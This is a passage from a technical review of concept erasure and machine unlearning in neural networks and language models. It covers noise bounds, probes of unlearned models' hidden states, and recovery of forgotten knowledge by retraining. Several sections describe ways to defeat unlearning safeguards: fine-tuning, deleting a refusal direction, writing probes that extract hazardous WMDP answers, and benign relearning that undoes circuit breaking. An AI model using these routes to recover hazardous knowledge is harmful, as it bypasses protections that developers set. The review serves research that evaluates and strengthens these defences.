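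The same $\epsilon$ gives a much tighter limit on accuracy. For every decoder at once, the true accuracy differs from the sample accuracy by at most $\epsilon/2$, here half a percentage point. If a balanced concept is independent of the code in the sample, no decoder of this code can exceed 50.5% accuracy. It would therefore be better to express this kind of certificate in accuracy than in bits. Such a certificate could also be given for an attribute like the one Zheng and colleagues infer. With six values, two sexes and 32,561 records not used to fit the attribute, the limit would be 1.3 percentage points above the best accuracy in the sample, whereas the interval for mutual information would extend 0.38 bits.

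The method becomes impractical as the number of possible values of the representation grows. For a two-valued concept, keeping $\epsilon/2$ to five points takes about 280 samples per possible value. A single 16-bit number has 65,536 values and would need 18 million samples, while a vector of 768 such numbers has $2^{12288}$ values. Rounding the vector to a few values first does not help, because rounding may lose information. As Stefani and colleagues say, the analysis then gives only the lower end of an interval for the original variable.

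A bottleneck limits mutual information without any need for samples. If a representation can take only $2^k$ values, its entropy is at most $k$ bits, so it holds at most $k$ bits about anything. This doesn't help with a two-valued concept, because even a one-bit code can store it exactly. The limit is more useful when the concept has many possible values. If the concept is a person's identity and a million people are equally likely, no decoder of an 8-bit code can name the right one with probability above 256 in a million.

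### Perfect erasure functions

Another approach is to design an eraser whose output is independent of the concept. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, study how much other information such an eraser can keep. If the eraser takes only the vector $X$ as input, the limit is $H(X \mid Z)$, the uncertainty that remains about $X$ when the concept $Z$ is known. Simai and colleagues' autoencoder aims for this same limit. An eraser that keeps more information than this leaks at least the excess, in bits, about the concept.

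Their construction assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors, that they outnumber the concept's values, and that no vector occurs in more than one group. It also requires the exact probability of every vector. Suppose there are only four equally common vectors, one each for women nurses, women surgeons, men nurses and men surgeons. The eraser maps both nurse vectors to one output and both surgeon vectors to another. The output is independent of gender, so no decoder can predict gender from it better than by guessing. It keeps one bit about the original vector, which is the maximum for an output independent of gender.

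The eraser can reach this maximum because the women's and men's probabilities are the same apart from their order. If half the women but only 20% of the men are nurses, the eraser needs randomness. It can send a random three-eighths of the male surgeons to the nurses' output, so both groups are again split evenly. With equal numbers of women and men, the output then keeps 0.62 bits, compared with a ceiling of 0.86. Finding the best random assignment is NP-hard for larger problems, so Chowdhury and colleagues use a greedy approximation, which loses some utility but does not weaken the independence.

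This method has two limitations. First, the information it keeps about the original vector may not be useful. In the equal case, the eraser could instead pair women nurses with men surgeons, and women surgeons with men nurses. The output would still be independent of gender and keep one bit, but no one could infer profession from it alone. Second, the eraser has to treat women's and men's vectors differently, so it must be able to tell them apart. It could not use this method on the encrypted gender without the key, which fits the suspicion that erasing is at least as hard as extracting.

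The guarantee becomes approximate on real data. A list of word vectors is finite, but an embedding model can produce a practically unlimited number of vectors for comments or biographies, and almost none will occur twice in a sample. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities by smoothing over the samples. They erased gender from GloVe vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments, and report less leakage than with earlier methods. But they measured leakage as the V-information that a trained classifier found, so these results are probe scores. The proof covers only the distributions that the eraser was built for, and new comments may not follow them.

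### Adding noise

Noise gives a limit that holds for every decoder and every distribution of vectors, without any need to know where the concept is stored. Suppose the engineer shortens any vector longer than 1, so that every vector $x$ has a norm of at most 1, and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate. If $Y$ is the noisy vector that others receive, then

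$$I(Y;Z) \;\le\; I(Y;X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(X,\sigma^2 I)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\big)\Big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert X\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first step follows from the data-processing inequality, because the noisy vector $Y$ depends on the concept only through $X$. The second step uses the fact that the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the average divergence between the distribution of $Y$ for a given $x$ and its overall distribution. Replacing the overall distribution with any other fixed one, here a Gaussian centred on zero, cannot lower this average. The number of dimensions does not appear in the result.

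With $\sigma = 2$, the limit is 1/8 of a nat, or 0.18 bits. The two-valued case of Fano's inequality converts this into accuracy. If a decoder is wrong with probability $e$ on a balanced concept, then

$$1 - H(e) \le 0.18$$

so $e$ is at least 25.5%, and no decoder can be right more than about 74.5% of the time. This covers a decoder that reads the twelfth digit and one that has the secret key, because the noise limits how much information of any kind gets through.

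A direct comparison gives a tighter limit on accuracy. Decoding is easiest when all the women's vectors are at one point with norm 1 and all the men's are at the opposite point. These points are a distance of 2 apart, so the best decoder is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 2$, this limits any decoder to 69.1% accuracy, however the vectors are arranged.

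| Noise $\sigma$ | Information at most | Accuracy limit from Fano | Exact accuracy limit | Exact limit after ten releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 95.2% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.18 bits | 74.5% | 69.1% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.007 bits | 55.0% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| 40 | 0.0005 bits | 51.2% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The last column shows why the guarantee applies only to a single release. If the engineer releases the same vector ten times with fresh noise, a decoder can average the copies and remove much of the noise. Drawing the noise once for each vector and reusing it prevents this. The guarantee also assumes that the recipient has no access to the original vector or to other activations computed from the same input.

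The guarantee severely reduces the vector's usefulness, because the same limits apply to everything it contains. With $\sigma = 2$, no classifier can separate equally common nurses and surgeons with more than 69.1% accuracy. An engineer who needs 90% accuracy for profession must reduce $\sigma$ to about 0.78, which also raises the limit on accuracy for gender to 90%. A particular set of vectors might reveal less about gender than that, but this bound can't be used to prove it.

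Yang and Ardakanian make a similar objection to differential privacy, a standard method of protecting individuals by adding calibrated noise. The noise suppresses information indiscriminately, so hiding a private attribute can badly damage a public one that is correlated with it. Adding noise only to the features that reveal the private attribute would require separating them completely from the rest, which researchers have found difficult. CLOAK instead uses a generative model to rewrite the sensor readings, with the aim of bringing an attacker's accuracy close to guessing. Its threat model assumes the attacker does not know whether the readings have been altered. An attacker who did know could train a new decoder on altered readings, and might do better.

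## What do probes of hidden states show about unlearned language models?

Unlearning methods for large language models lack the kind of limit that added noise provides. Developers mostly test them by asking the model for the forgotten material. Four studies from 2026 instead examine the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes as the model processes a text. Three find traces of forgotten material that do not appear in the model's answers, and the fourth concludes that the material is gone. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the probes are trained to predict.

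### Benchmarks and methods

Most of this work uses three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to make it forget some of the authors. MUSE uses BBC News articles and Harry Potter material, and tests whether the model can still continue a passage word for word or answer questions about it. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

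The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the forgotten text becomes less probable. Gradient difference also trains the model on text it should keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forgotten answers as responses the model should avoid, using the original model for comparison, and SimNPO is a version without that comparison. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states of forgotten text at chosen layers towards a fixed random vector and keeps those of other text close to their original values.

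### Information that two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared each model before and after unlearning. Let $Z$ be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if the model should keep it. $B$ is the text's vector in the model before unlearning and $U$ its vector afterwards. The information that each vector has about $Z$ splits into a shared part and a part of its own:

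$$I(Z;B) = I_{\text{unlearned}} + I_{\text{residual}}, \qquad I(Z;U) = I_{\text{new}} + I_{\text{residual}}$$

The residual is what both vectors reveal about membership of the forget set. To estimate it, the researchers train two logistic probes on the final hidden layer, $f_1$ on $B$ and $f_2$ on $U$, and require them to give the same probabilities for every text:

$$I_{\text{residual}} = H(Z) - \min_{f_1(B)=f_2(U)} \tfrac12\big[H_{f_1}(Z \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Z \mid U)\big]$$

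Here $H_f$ is a probe's log loss. In practice, a penalty on disagreement replaces the strict requirement. The table gives the paper's results for Llama, Meta's open model, on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of the retrained reference.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
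| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

If the groups are equal in size and the probe is equally confident in every answer, the residuals correspond to accuracies of about 86% for gradient ascent, 79% for NPO, 67% for RMU and 53% for the retrained model. RMU also had the lowest residual on two other model families, Gemma and Qwen. On Gemma its forget quality was only 0.56, so the residual and forget quality can rank methods differently.

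The last column, which is not in the paper, is the sum of the unlearned and residual columns. By the first equation, this sum equals $I(Z;B)$, which depends only on the model before unlearning, so it should be the same in every row. Instead, it rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and it rises similarly for Gemma and Qwen. At least one of the two columns therefore does not measure what the equations define.

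It is also unclear what the membership information consists of. TOFU's forget set is an arbitrary selection of invented authors. Before unlearning, the model has trained on both the selected authors and the rest, so its knowledge doesn't distinguish the ones that will be forgotten. A probe can separate the groups only by identifying particular authors, whom the questions often name. A retrained model receives the same names, so its vectors should reveal membership too, but its residual is almost zero.

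The agreement requirement may explain this. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so the two probes can easily agree if the method changes little. A retrained model's vectors come from a separate training run, so a probe on them will probably make different mistakes from a probe on the original. The residual may therefore partly measure how far a method has moved the vectors, which would also fit the low value for RMU.

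### A residual of zero is not a certificate

Goel and colleagues suggest that a residual approaching zero could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". But they also describe their estimate as a lower bound on the shared information and acknowledge that they cannot provide certified guarantees. These statements conflict, because the true value could still be large when a lower bound is near zero.

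Even an exact residual can miss information that remains in $U$. Suppose that $B$ determines membership exactly, and that $U$ contains a copy of the same bit that is wrong for a random 10% of texts. Someone who sees only $U$ can identify the forget set with 90% accuracy, which requires 0.53 bits of information. But all four combinations of the two bits occur, so a probe of $B$ and a probe of $U$ that must always agree can only give the same answer for every text. The residual is therefore zero, and the audit counts the whole bit as unlearned.

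Penalizing disagreement between the probes, instead of requiring exact agreement, can cause the opposite error. If the penalty is too weak, the probe on $B$ can predict membership well while the probe on $U$ performs at chance, and the estimate can reach half a bit even though $U$ contains no information about membership. The tiny value for the retrained model suggests that the penalty was strong enough to avoid this, but the estimate is a guaranteed lower bound only if the probes agree exactly.

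The paper links probe errors to information with a version of Fano's inequality that is empty for a two-valued label:

$$P(\text{error}) \ge \frac{H(Z) - I(Z;U) - \log 2}{\log 2}$$

The entropy of a two-valued label is at most $\log 2$, so the right-hand side is never above zero. Since an error rate cannot be negative, the bound rules out no possible error rate. The sharper version in the first section supports the researchers' conclusion that an accurate probe implies information about the label.

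The residual partly predicts whether an attack will succeed. Goel and colleagues correlated it with the success of two attacks meant to recover the forgotten material. One trains the model a little further, and the other deletes a direction associated with refusing to answer. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for further training and 0.45 to 0.56 for the deletion. Min-K%++, which uses word probabilities to judge whether a text was in the training data, had correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in attack success, so a low residual does not show that a particular model would withstand an attack.

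The researchers also use the two probes as a filter that blocks an answer when both confidently assign the question to the forget set. For Llama after RMU, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But the first probe uses vectors from the model before unlearning, so the operator would have to keep running the model that still contains the data.

### Hidden content that the output layer ignores

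In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for the forgotten content itself. Their argument begins with the output layer, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for every possible next word. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose one coordinate of the vector records whether an event took place in 2004 or 2005, and that coordinate adds the same amount to every word's score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the addition doesn't change the probabilities. The year then can't be inferred from the model's answers, but it can still be read from the coordinate.

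Their theorem is a general version. Let $S$ be the secret, $R$ the hidden vector, $C$ the text so far and $T$ the next word. If a direction in the vector can change the differences between scores only by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, then

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \ln\Big(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;T \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along that direction for a given secret, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around it, and $N$ is entropy power, a measure of spread for continuous quantities. The output layer determines $\varepsilon$ and the earlier layers determine $N$, so the second quantity can vanish while the first stays large.

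The theorem adds less to the example than it seems to. If the secret has finitely many possible values, as a year does, $N$ is zero and so is the lower bound. The proof also needs noise that is independent of both the text and the secret, but in the paper's setup the network computes $R$ from the text without noise. Fixing the text therefore fixes $R$, and the next word can give no further information about the secret in any model, unlearned or not. The example with the year is still valid, but experiments are needed to show whether real unlearning methods leave content hidden in this way.

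### A probe that writes answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues copied the unlearned model's output layer and attached the copy to an earlier layer. They trained the copy on 80% of the forget set to produce the correct answers from that layer's vectors, then had it write answers to the remaining 20%. This probe is linear for each word, like the linear probes in earlier work, but it chooses from the whole vocabulary and builds an answer one word at a time.

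On all three benchmarks, the probe recovered forgotten material that the models no longer produced. On MUSE's news articles, the unlearned models could hardly continue a passage word for word, but the probe recovered substantial parts of the passages at several layers. When asked for the year of a party mentioned in one article, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while a probe three layers below the last layer gave the correct year, 2005.

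The probe has an advantage over the model's own output layer because it has trained on most of the forget set. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If the researchers split them at random, about 16 of each author's 20 questions went into the probe's training data, and those answers may help with the other four. The probe is also large, with about 131 million weights in the MUSE question test, where it trains on 80 questions. Some of its success could therefore come from what it learned in training.

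Running the same probe on a model retrained without the forget set would measure this effect. Reisizadeh and colleagues give scores for the original and unlearned models but not for a retrained one. Their results show that someone with the hidden states and most of the forget set can answer questions about the rest. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of this ability comes from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

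### The logit lens

Before training, the writing probe is essentially the logit lens, a standard tool that applies a model's own output layer to the vectors of an earlier layer. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, used this untrained probe to argue that their method removes knowledge instead of merely suppressing answers.

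One study tested whether unlearning in a few languages carries over to others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on school chemistry, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and on history and law. They then applied RMU to a single layer, using only English, Spanish and Portuguese text. At layer 30 of 32, RMU had almost no effect on the chemistry answers. At layer 2, it removed the chemistry but also ruined history and law in the languages not used for unlearning, with accuracy in German falling from 58% to 1%. At layer 9, chemistry accuracy fell to 2% or less in all seven languages tested, while average accuracy on history and law fell only from 59% to 55%.

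After changes to the middle layers, the lens's probability for the correct chemistry answer dropped from about 29% to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. In Hindi, the probability for correct history and law answers stayed near 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that the method removed the knowledge from the internal representations.

This does not follow. The lens applies a fixed linear map designed for last-layer vectors, and RMU deliberately moves vectors away from their usual positions. If RMU moved the chemistry information to directions that the output layer does not use, the lens would show the same drop. In the cases they describe, the lens also agreed with the model's answers, so it added little to the behavioural test. A probe trained on the altered vectors would have been a better check.

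The near-zero accuracy suggests something other than ignorance, because a model that knew no chemistry but still chose one of the four options would be right about a quarter of the time. Llama scored only 3–12% even before the fine-tuning, so the test probably also depends on whether the model answers in the expected form.

### Conflicting verdicts on RMU

RMU left the least residual information in the audit by Goel and colleagues. According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, its developers also found that it did well against linear probes trying to answer WMDP's multiple-choice questions. But RMU did worse than NPO and SimNPO in the writing test on WMDP's biology questions, because a trained probe could write more of the hazardous answers from its hidden states than from theirs. This was despite RMU having the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the three, at 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO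 and 41.6% for SimNPO.

Both conclusions can be right because one study probes for membership in the forget set and the other probes for content. If a method replaced the vector of every forgotten text with the same constant, a probe could identify the forget set perfectly even though all the content was gone. Conversely, a vector could contain the answer to a question without showing whether the question was in the forget set. A multiple-choice test is also easier for an unlearning method to pass than one that requires a written answer, since the method only has to change the ranking of four options.

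The settings differ too. Goel and colleagues measured the residual only at the final layer, while the writing probe also used earlier layers. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and RMU did not succeed even at the level of outputs. RMU lowered the rate of correct answers from 26.7% to 17.4%, but when they sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage score was 96.7, higher than the original model's 84.3. A differently tuned RMU might give a different result.

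The content probe is more relevant to concerns about dangerous knowledge. The membership probe matters more for privacy, where learning that a person's data was in the forget set can itself do harm.

### A remedy and its tests

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, a method that uses writing probes at four layers as adversaries during unlearning. When Elazar and Goldberg trained a model on tweets against an adversary, newly trained classifiers still recovered information the adversary had missed.

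The researchers trained fresh probes on the finished model, but these were the same kind of probe they had used in training. Their published example of a failed probe comes from layer 28 of the MUSE model, one of the four layers that PARS had trained against. They also tested the model by sampling many answers and by using adversarial prompts, further training and Min-K%++. They did not try any other family of probe on the hidden states, such as a kernel machine or a probe with several layers.

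The measured gains are smaller than those claimed in the paper's introduction. According to the introduction, forgetting on TOFU is perfect and leakage over 64 samples fell by 82.7%. In the results, the rate of correct answers falls from 26.7% to 13.0%, and the leakage score falls from 84.3 to 73.7, a reduction of about 13%.

PARS may introduce a new leak through a result that the researchers count as a success. Min-K%++ measures how many standard deviations the least expected words of a text fall below the average, and researchers read lower scores as less memorisation. The forgotten texts scored −1.8 on the original model, between −3.1 and −6.3 after the other methods, and −104.6 after PARS. A text that the model had never seen would be very unlikely to score so low. Anyone who can compute the score could use these extreme values to identify the texts the developer had tried to delete.

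### When a probe is always wrong

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, report a similar case in which a probe's accuracy fell to zero. Their linear probe is meant to detect whether a model has memorised a passage. They paired well-known texts, such as the opening of a software licence, with paraphrases that the model had not memorised. They trained the probe on all the pairs but one, tested it on the pair left out, and repeated this for every pair. The probe can succeed only by using something that memorised passages have in common.

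The probe succeeded on three pretrained models, but part of the effect has nothing to do with memory. On Pythia-70M, a small open model, its accuracy was on average 32 percentage points higher across the layers than that of a probe that separates two sets of paraphrases. In the same network with random weights, the advantage averaged 19 points but disappeared by the last layer.

They then applied several unlearning methods to Pythia-70M. Recall is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the memorised passages.

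| Method | Fall in recall (nats per token) | Probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.2 | 92.9% |
| NPO | 19.0 | 92.9% |
| RMU | 0.02 | 85.7% |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.3 | 0% |

These accuracies are consistent with 13, 12 and 0 correct answers out of 14, the total that seven pairs would give, so RMU differs from the first three rows by one answer. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the best score over five layers, counting reversed predictions too, reached 92.9% about one time in twenty. This sample is too small to rank the methods. RMU also barely reduced recall here, so we can learn little from its row about a successful use of RMU.

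Stronger evidence comes from a tiny model trained to memorise nine invented strings. It was then made to imitate a second model, which had been trained on the same openings with random continuations and so had nothing to memorise. Afterwards, the first model gave the strings almost no probability and predicted other text as well as before. Yet the probe reached 92.2% on the first model, compared with 66.1% on the second. The second model is a proper reference, and the comparison shows that matching another model's outputs need not produce matching hidden states.

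However, the model does not use this signature to recite. When the researchers deleted the probe's direction at one layer of Pythia-70M, the probe's advantage there fell from 64 to 16 points, but recall fell by at most 0.12 nats per token. The signature also differed for a string the researchers inserted by fine-tuning, which a probe for naturally memorised text could not detect. This difference matters for TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to insert the facts to be forgotten.

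Probe-geometry alignment, the researchers' own method, trains the model to remove the difference between memorised and control passages along the direction that the probe reads, and updates this direction as the model changes. A newly trained probe then got every answer wrong. Rupa and Andy conclude that the method had reversed the signal without removing it, because flipping the probe's answers makes them all correct. They recommend reporting either the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy, whichever is higher.

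But a simple swap of signs would not make a new probe fail, because the probe learns the current signs from its training labels. The probe can be wrong every time only if the held-out pair differs systematically from its training pairs.

Testing one pair at a time can produce exactly this pattern. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two vectors in pair $i$, and suppose the method has made the class averages equal over all $n$ pairs, so the differences add up to zero. With pair $j$ left out, the average difference among the others is

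$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \ne j}\delta_i = -\frac{\delta_j}{n-1}$$

It points the opposite way from the difference in the left-out pair, so a probe that compares class averages will rank that pair incorrectly every time, even if the vectors are pure noise. Logistic regression tends to behave similarly on samples this small.

A result on GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, supports this explanation. The researchers deleted two directions from its hidden states and did no training. Deleting a direction cannot reverse it, yet a new probe was right 6.1% of the time. Equal averages would explain this if the researchers chose the two directions using all the passages.

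An accuracy of zero therefore establishes neither erasure nor a signal that works on other passages. Applying the flipped probe to memorised passages that played no part in the alignment would test for such a signal. If the probe still does well, the signal has survived. Rupa and Andy excluded each test passage from the probe's training but included it in the alignment.

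## Does recovery by further training test removal better than probing?

A probe reads a network's hidden vectors, so it can miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but doesn't reach those vectors. Suppose one block of a language model's weights supplies the dates of historical events, and an unlearning method adds a switch that cuts off this block whenever a question mentions the World Health Organization (WHO). The hidden vectors then no longer depend on the year the WHO was founded, so no probe can read it. But the year is still in the weights, and resetting the switch would make it available to the hidden vectors again.

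Testers look for remaining knowledge by training the model a little further and measuring how many forgotten facts return. This can reveal knowledge that probes miss, but a high score may only mean that the model learned the facts during the extra training. To rule that out, testers need carefully chosen training data and a comparison with other models.

### Knowledge in the weights

In earlier sections, the concept varied from one input to the next, as gender does between biographies. The WHO's founding year doesn't vary. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore treat it as something that the training data could have given differently. Let $Y$ be the year in the training data, either 1948 or 1949, let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

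$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

Someone who saw only the unlearned weights could then not tell which year the training data contained. For a given question, the hidden vector $h$ depends on $Y$ only through the weights, so the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(h;Y) \le I(U(\theta);Y)$$

In the example with the switch, the left side is 0 and the right side is one bit if the two years were equally likely. Deeb and Roger point to a real case, RMU, which scrambles a model's hidden states on text it is meant to forget. Probes of RMU models do badly, but people have extracted the information with well-chosen prompts.

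### Training on some facts and testing others

Retraining a model on the facts it was made to forget reveals little about whether they were removed, because a capable model could learn them from scratch. Deeb and Roger therefore collected facts that a model can't infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths and tested it on the rest. This retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such answers without teaching the model the answers to the test questions.

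They used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Each run retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights after unlearning.

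The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that guessed at random would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which restores 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

This matters for a second set of facts, the birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger added to the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, and it scored at most 31.2%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give.

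The test can detect fine-tuned facts that are still present. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger stored birth years in the first half of the layers, then froze those layers and unlearned the birth years by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%. Fine-tuned facts therefore seem easier to remove than facts from the original training, and benchmarks such as TOFU, which rely on fine-tuned facts, may make unlearning methods look better than they are.

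Failure to recover the facts still doesn't prove they were removed. As Deeb and Roger acknowledge, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Like a probe's accuracy, the accuracy after retraining sets a lower limit on how much of the information remains in the model.

### Recovery from harmless data

Later work found that forgotten material can return even when the new training data has little to do with it. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. For many unlearning methods, fine-tuning on only the pictures meant to be kept raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A reference model retrained without the unlearned pictures stayed at 50% under the same fine-tuning.

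Using unusual pictures mattered because a model can recognise a typical aeroplane from having seen others, so unlearned and retrained models behaved alike on typical ones. A recovery test can detect surviving knowledge only if a model that never had the data would do worse.

With language models, the format of the text used for further training can matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on questions in the same format about different people or things restored forgotten answers, but training on text about the same people or things in a different format did not. A tester who chose the training data by topic alone could wrongly conclude that a model had forgotten the answers.

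*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, as measured by WMDP's biology questions.

Some researchers measure forgetting by how long a model takes to relearn. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also proposes an unlearning method that makes relearning slower. But a method can slow training without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. After searching longer for suitable training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

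### Reading the erasure in the weights

In a large model, nobody can inspect the weights to see whether a fact is still there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to make this possible. Each has two layers and learns a logical formula such as

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8) \vee \dots$$

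The network should answer yes if all the variables in at least one bracket, or clause, are true. The researchers treat one clause as the concept to remove. Some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, so the clause is visible in the weights. Other neurons suppress false positives.

The researchers compared three ways of removing a clause: gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on examples of the other clauses. They tuned all three methods so that the network no longer recognised the clause but still recognised the other clauses.

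They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs and recorded when it again recognised at least 80% of examples of the removed clause. The table gives medians for formulas whose clauses share no variables. Distance is the cosine distance between the clause's old and new weights, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

| Method | Distance | Trained on the removed clause | Trained on the other clauses | Trained on all clauses |
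|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs (54% of runs never recovered) | 9 epochs |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% never recovered) | 10 epochs |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 epochs | never | never |

Gradient ascent and task vectors stopped the network from recognising the clause but left its encoding almost unchanged. Training on the other clauses often reversed this shallow erasure. When clauses shared variables, the share of gradient-ascent runs that never recovered fell from 54% to 17%, and every task-vector run recovered.

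To see how recovery happened, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes for each neuron and clause. Let $d_0$ be the difference between the original and the erased weights, and $d_f$ the difference between the fine-tuned and the erased weights. They measured how much of $d_f$ lies along $d_0$:

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}$$

A random change would average 0.42 for a four-variable clause and 0.29 for an eight-variable clause. After task-vector erasure, the averages were between 0.91 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, they were at least 0.85 for the removed clause and at least 0.71 for the others. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding. Random drift away from a fragile erasure would not produce such high values.

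The measure ignores sign, so a change directly away from the original weights would also score 1, although the clause's return suggests that the weights moved back. Symmetry may also explain some of the high values. The variables in a clause play the same role, so training tends to change their weights by similar amounts. Both $d_0$ and $d_f$ could then be close to multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1), and the fraction would be near 1 even if the network had retained nothing specific.

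A similar process may explain recovery in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies models that represent each entity as a vector. To make a model forget a fact, an unlearning method moves the vectors of its entities, which also makes the model worse at other true facts about them. Later training on those other facts moves the vectors back, and the forgotten fact returns.

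Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned models whose weights were farther from the original model's resisted recovery better. But distance alone doesn't prove removal, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes.

The distilled networks never recovered the removed clause when trained on the other clauses, but they also failed to recover it when trained on all the clauses, including the removed one. With this mixture, 60 epochs may have been too few to learn the clause at all, so the failure to recover it from the other clauses is weak evidence of what the networks had retained.

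### How much of the recovery is general ability?

Fast relearning may mean that a model still has the knowledge, or only that it learns quickly. Sharma and Khattar tested the second possibility in the same study as the precision results in the section on linear erasure. They placed a LEACE eraser after the last block of an image classifier and kept the eraser fixed while training the block and a new output layer to distinguish two kinds of object. They gave the same training to an unedited model, a model with a random edit in place of the eraser, and a model whose last block they reset to random weights.

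| Model | Accuracy before training | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With LEACE | 50.2% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Undefended | 49.7% | 91.5% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Random edit | 49.6% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Last block reset | 50.7% | 79.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% |

The eraser did not measurably slow the training, at least from step 10, where the measurements begin. The model with the eraser rose from 50% to 92% in ten steps, but the undefended model also started at chance, because its output layer was new, and it learned just as fast. Without the controls, the rise would look like the return of hidden knowledge.

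These results don't show how much information the models already had about the two kinds of object. Ten steps used up to 1,280 labelled pictures, which may be enough to teach the distinction to any model with good visual features. The reset model started more slowly, which shows that earlier training helped, but resetting the block destroys general features as well as anything specific to the two objects. As Sharma and Khattar say, the missing control is a model whose earlier training never included those objects.

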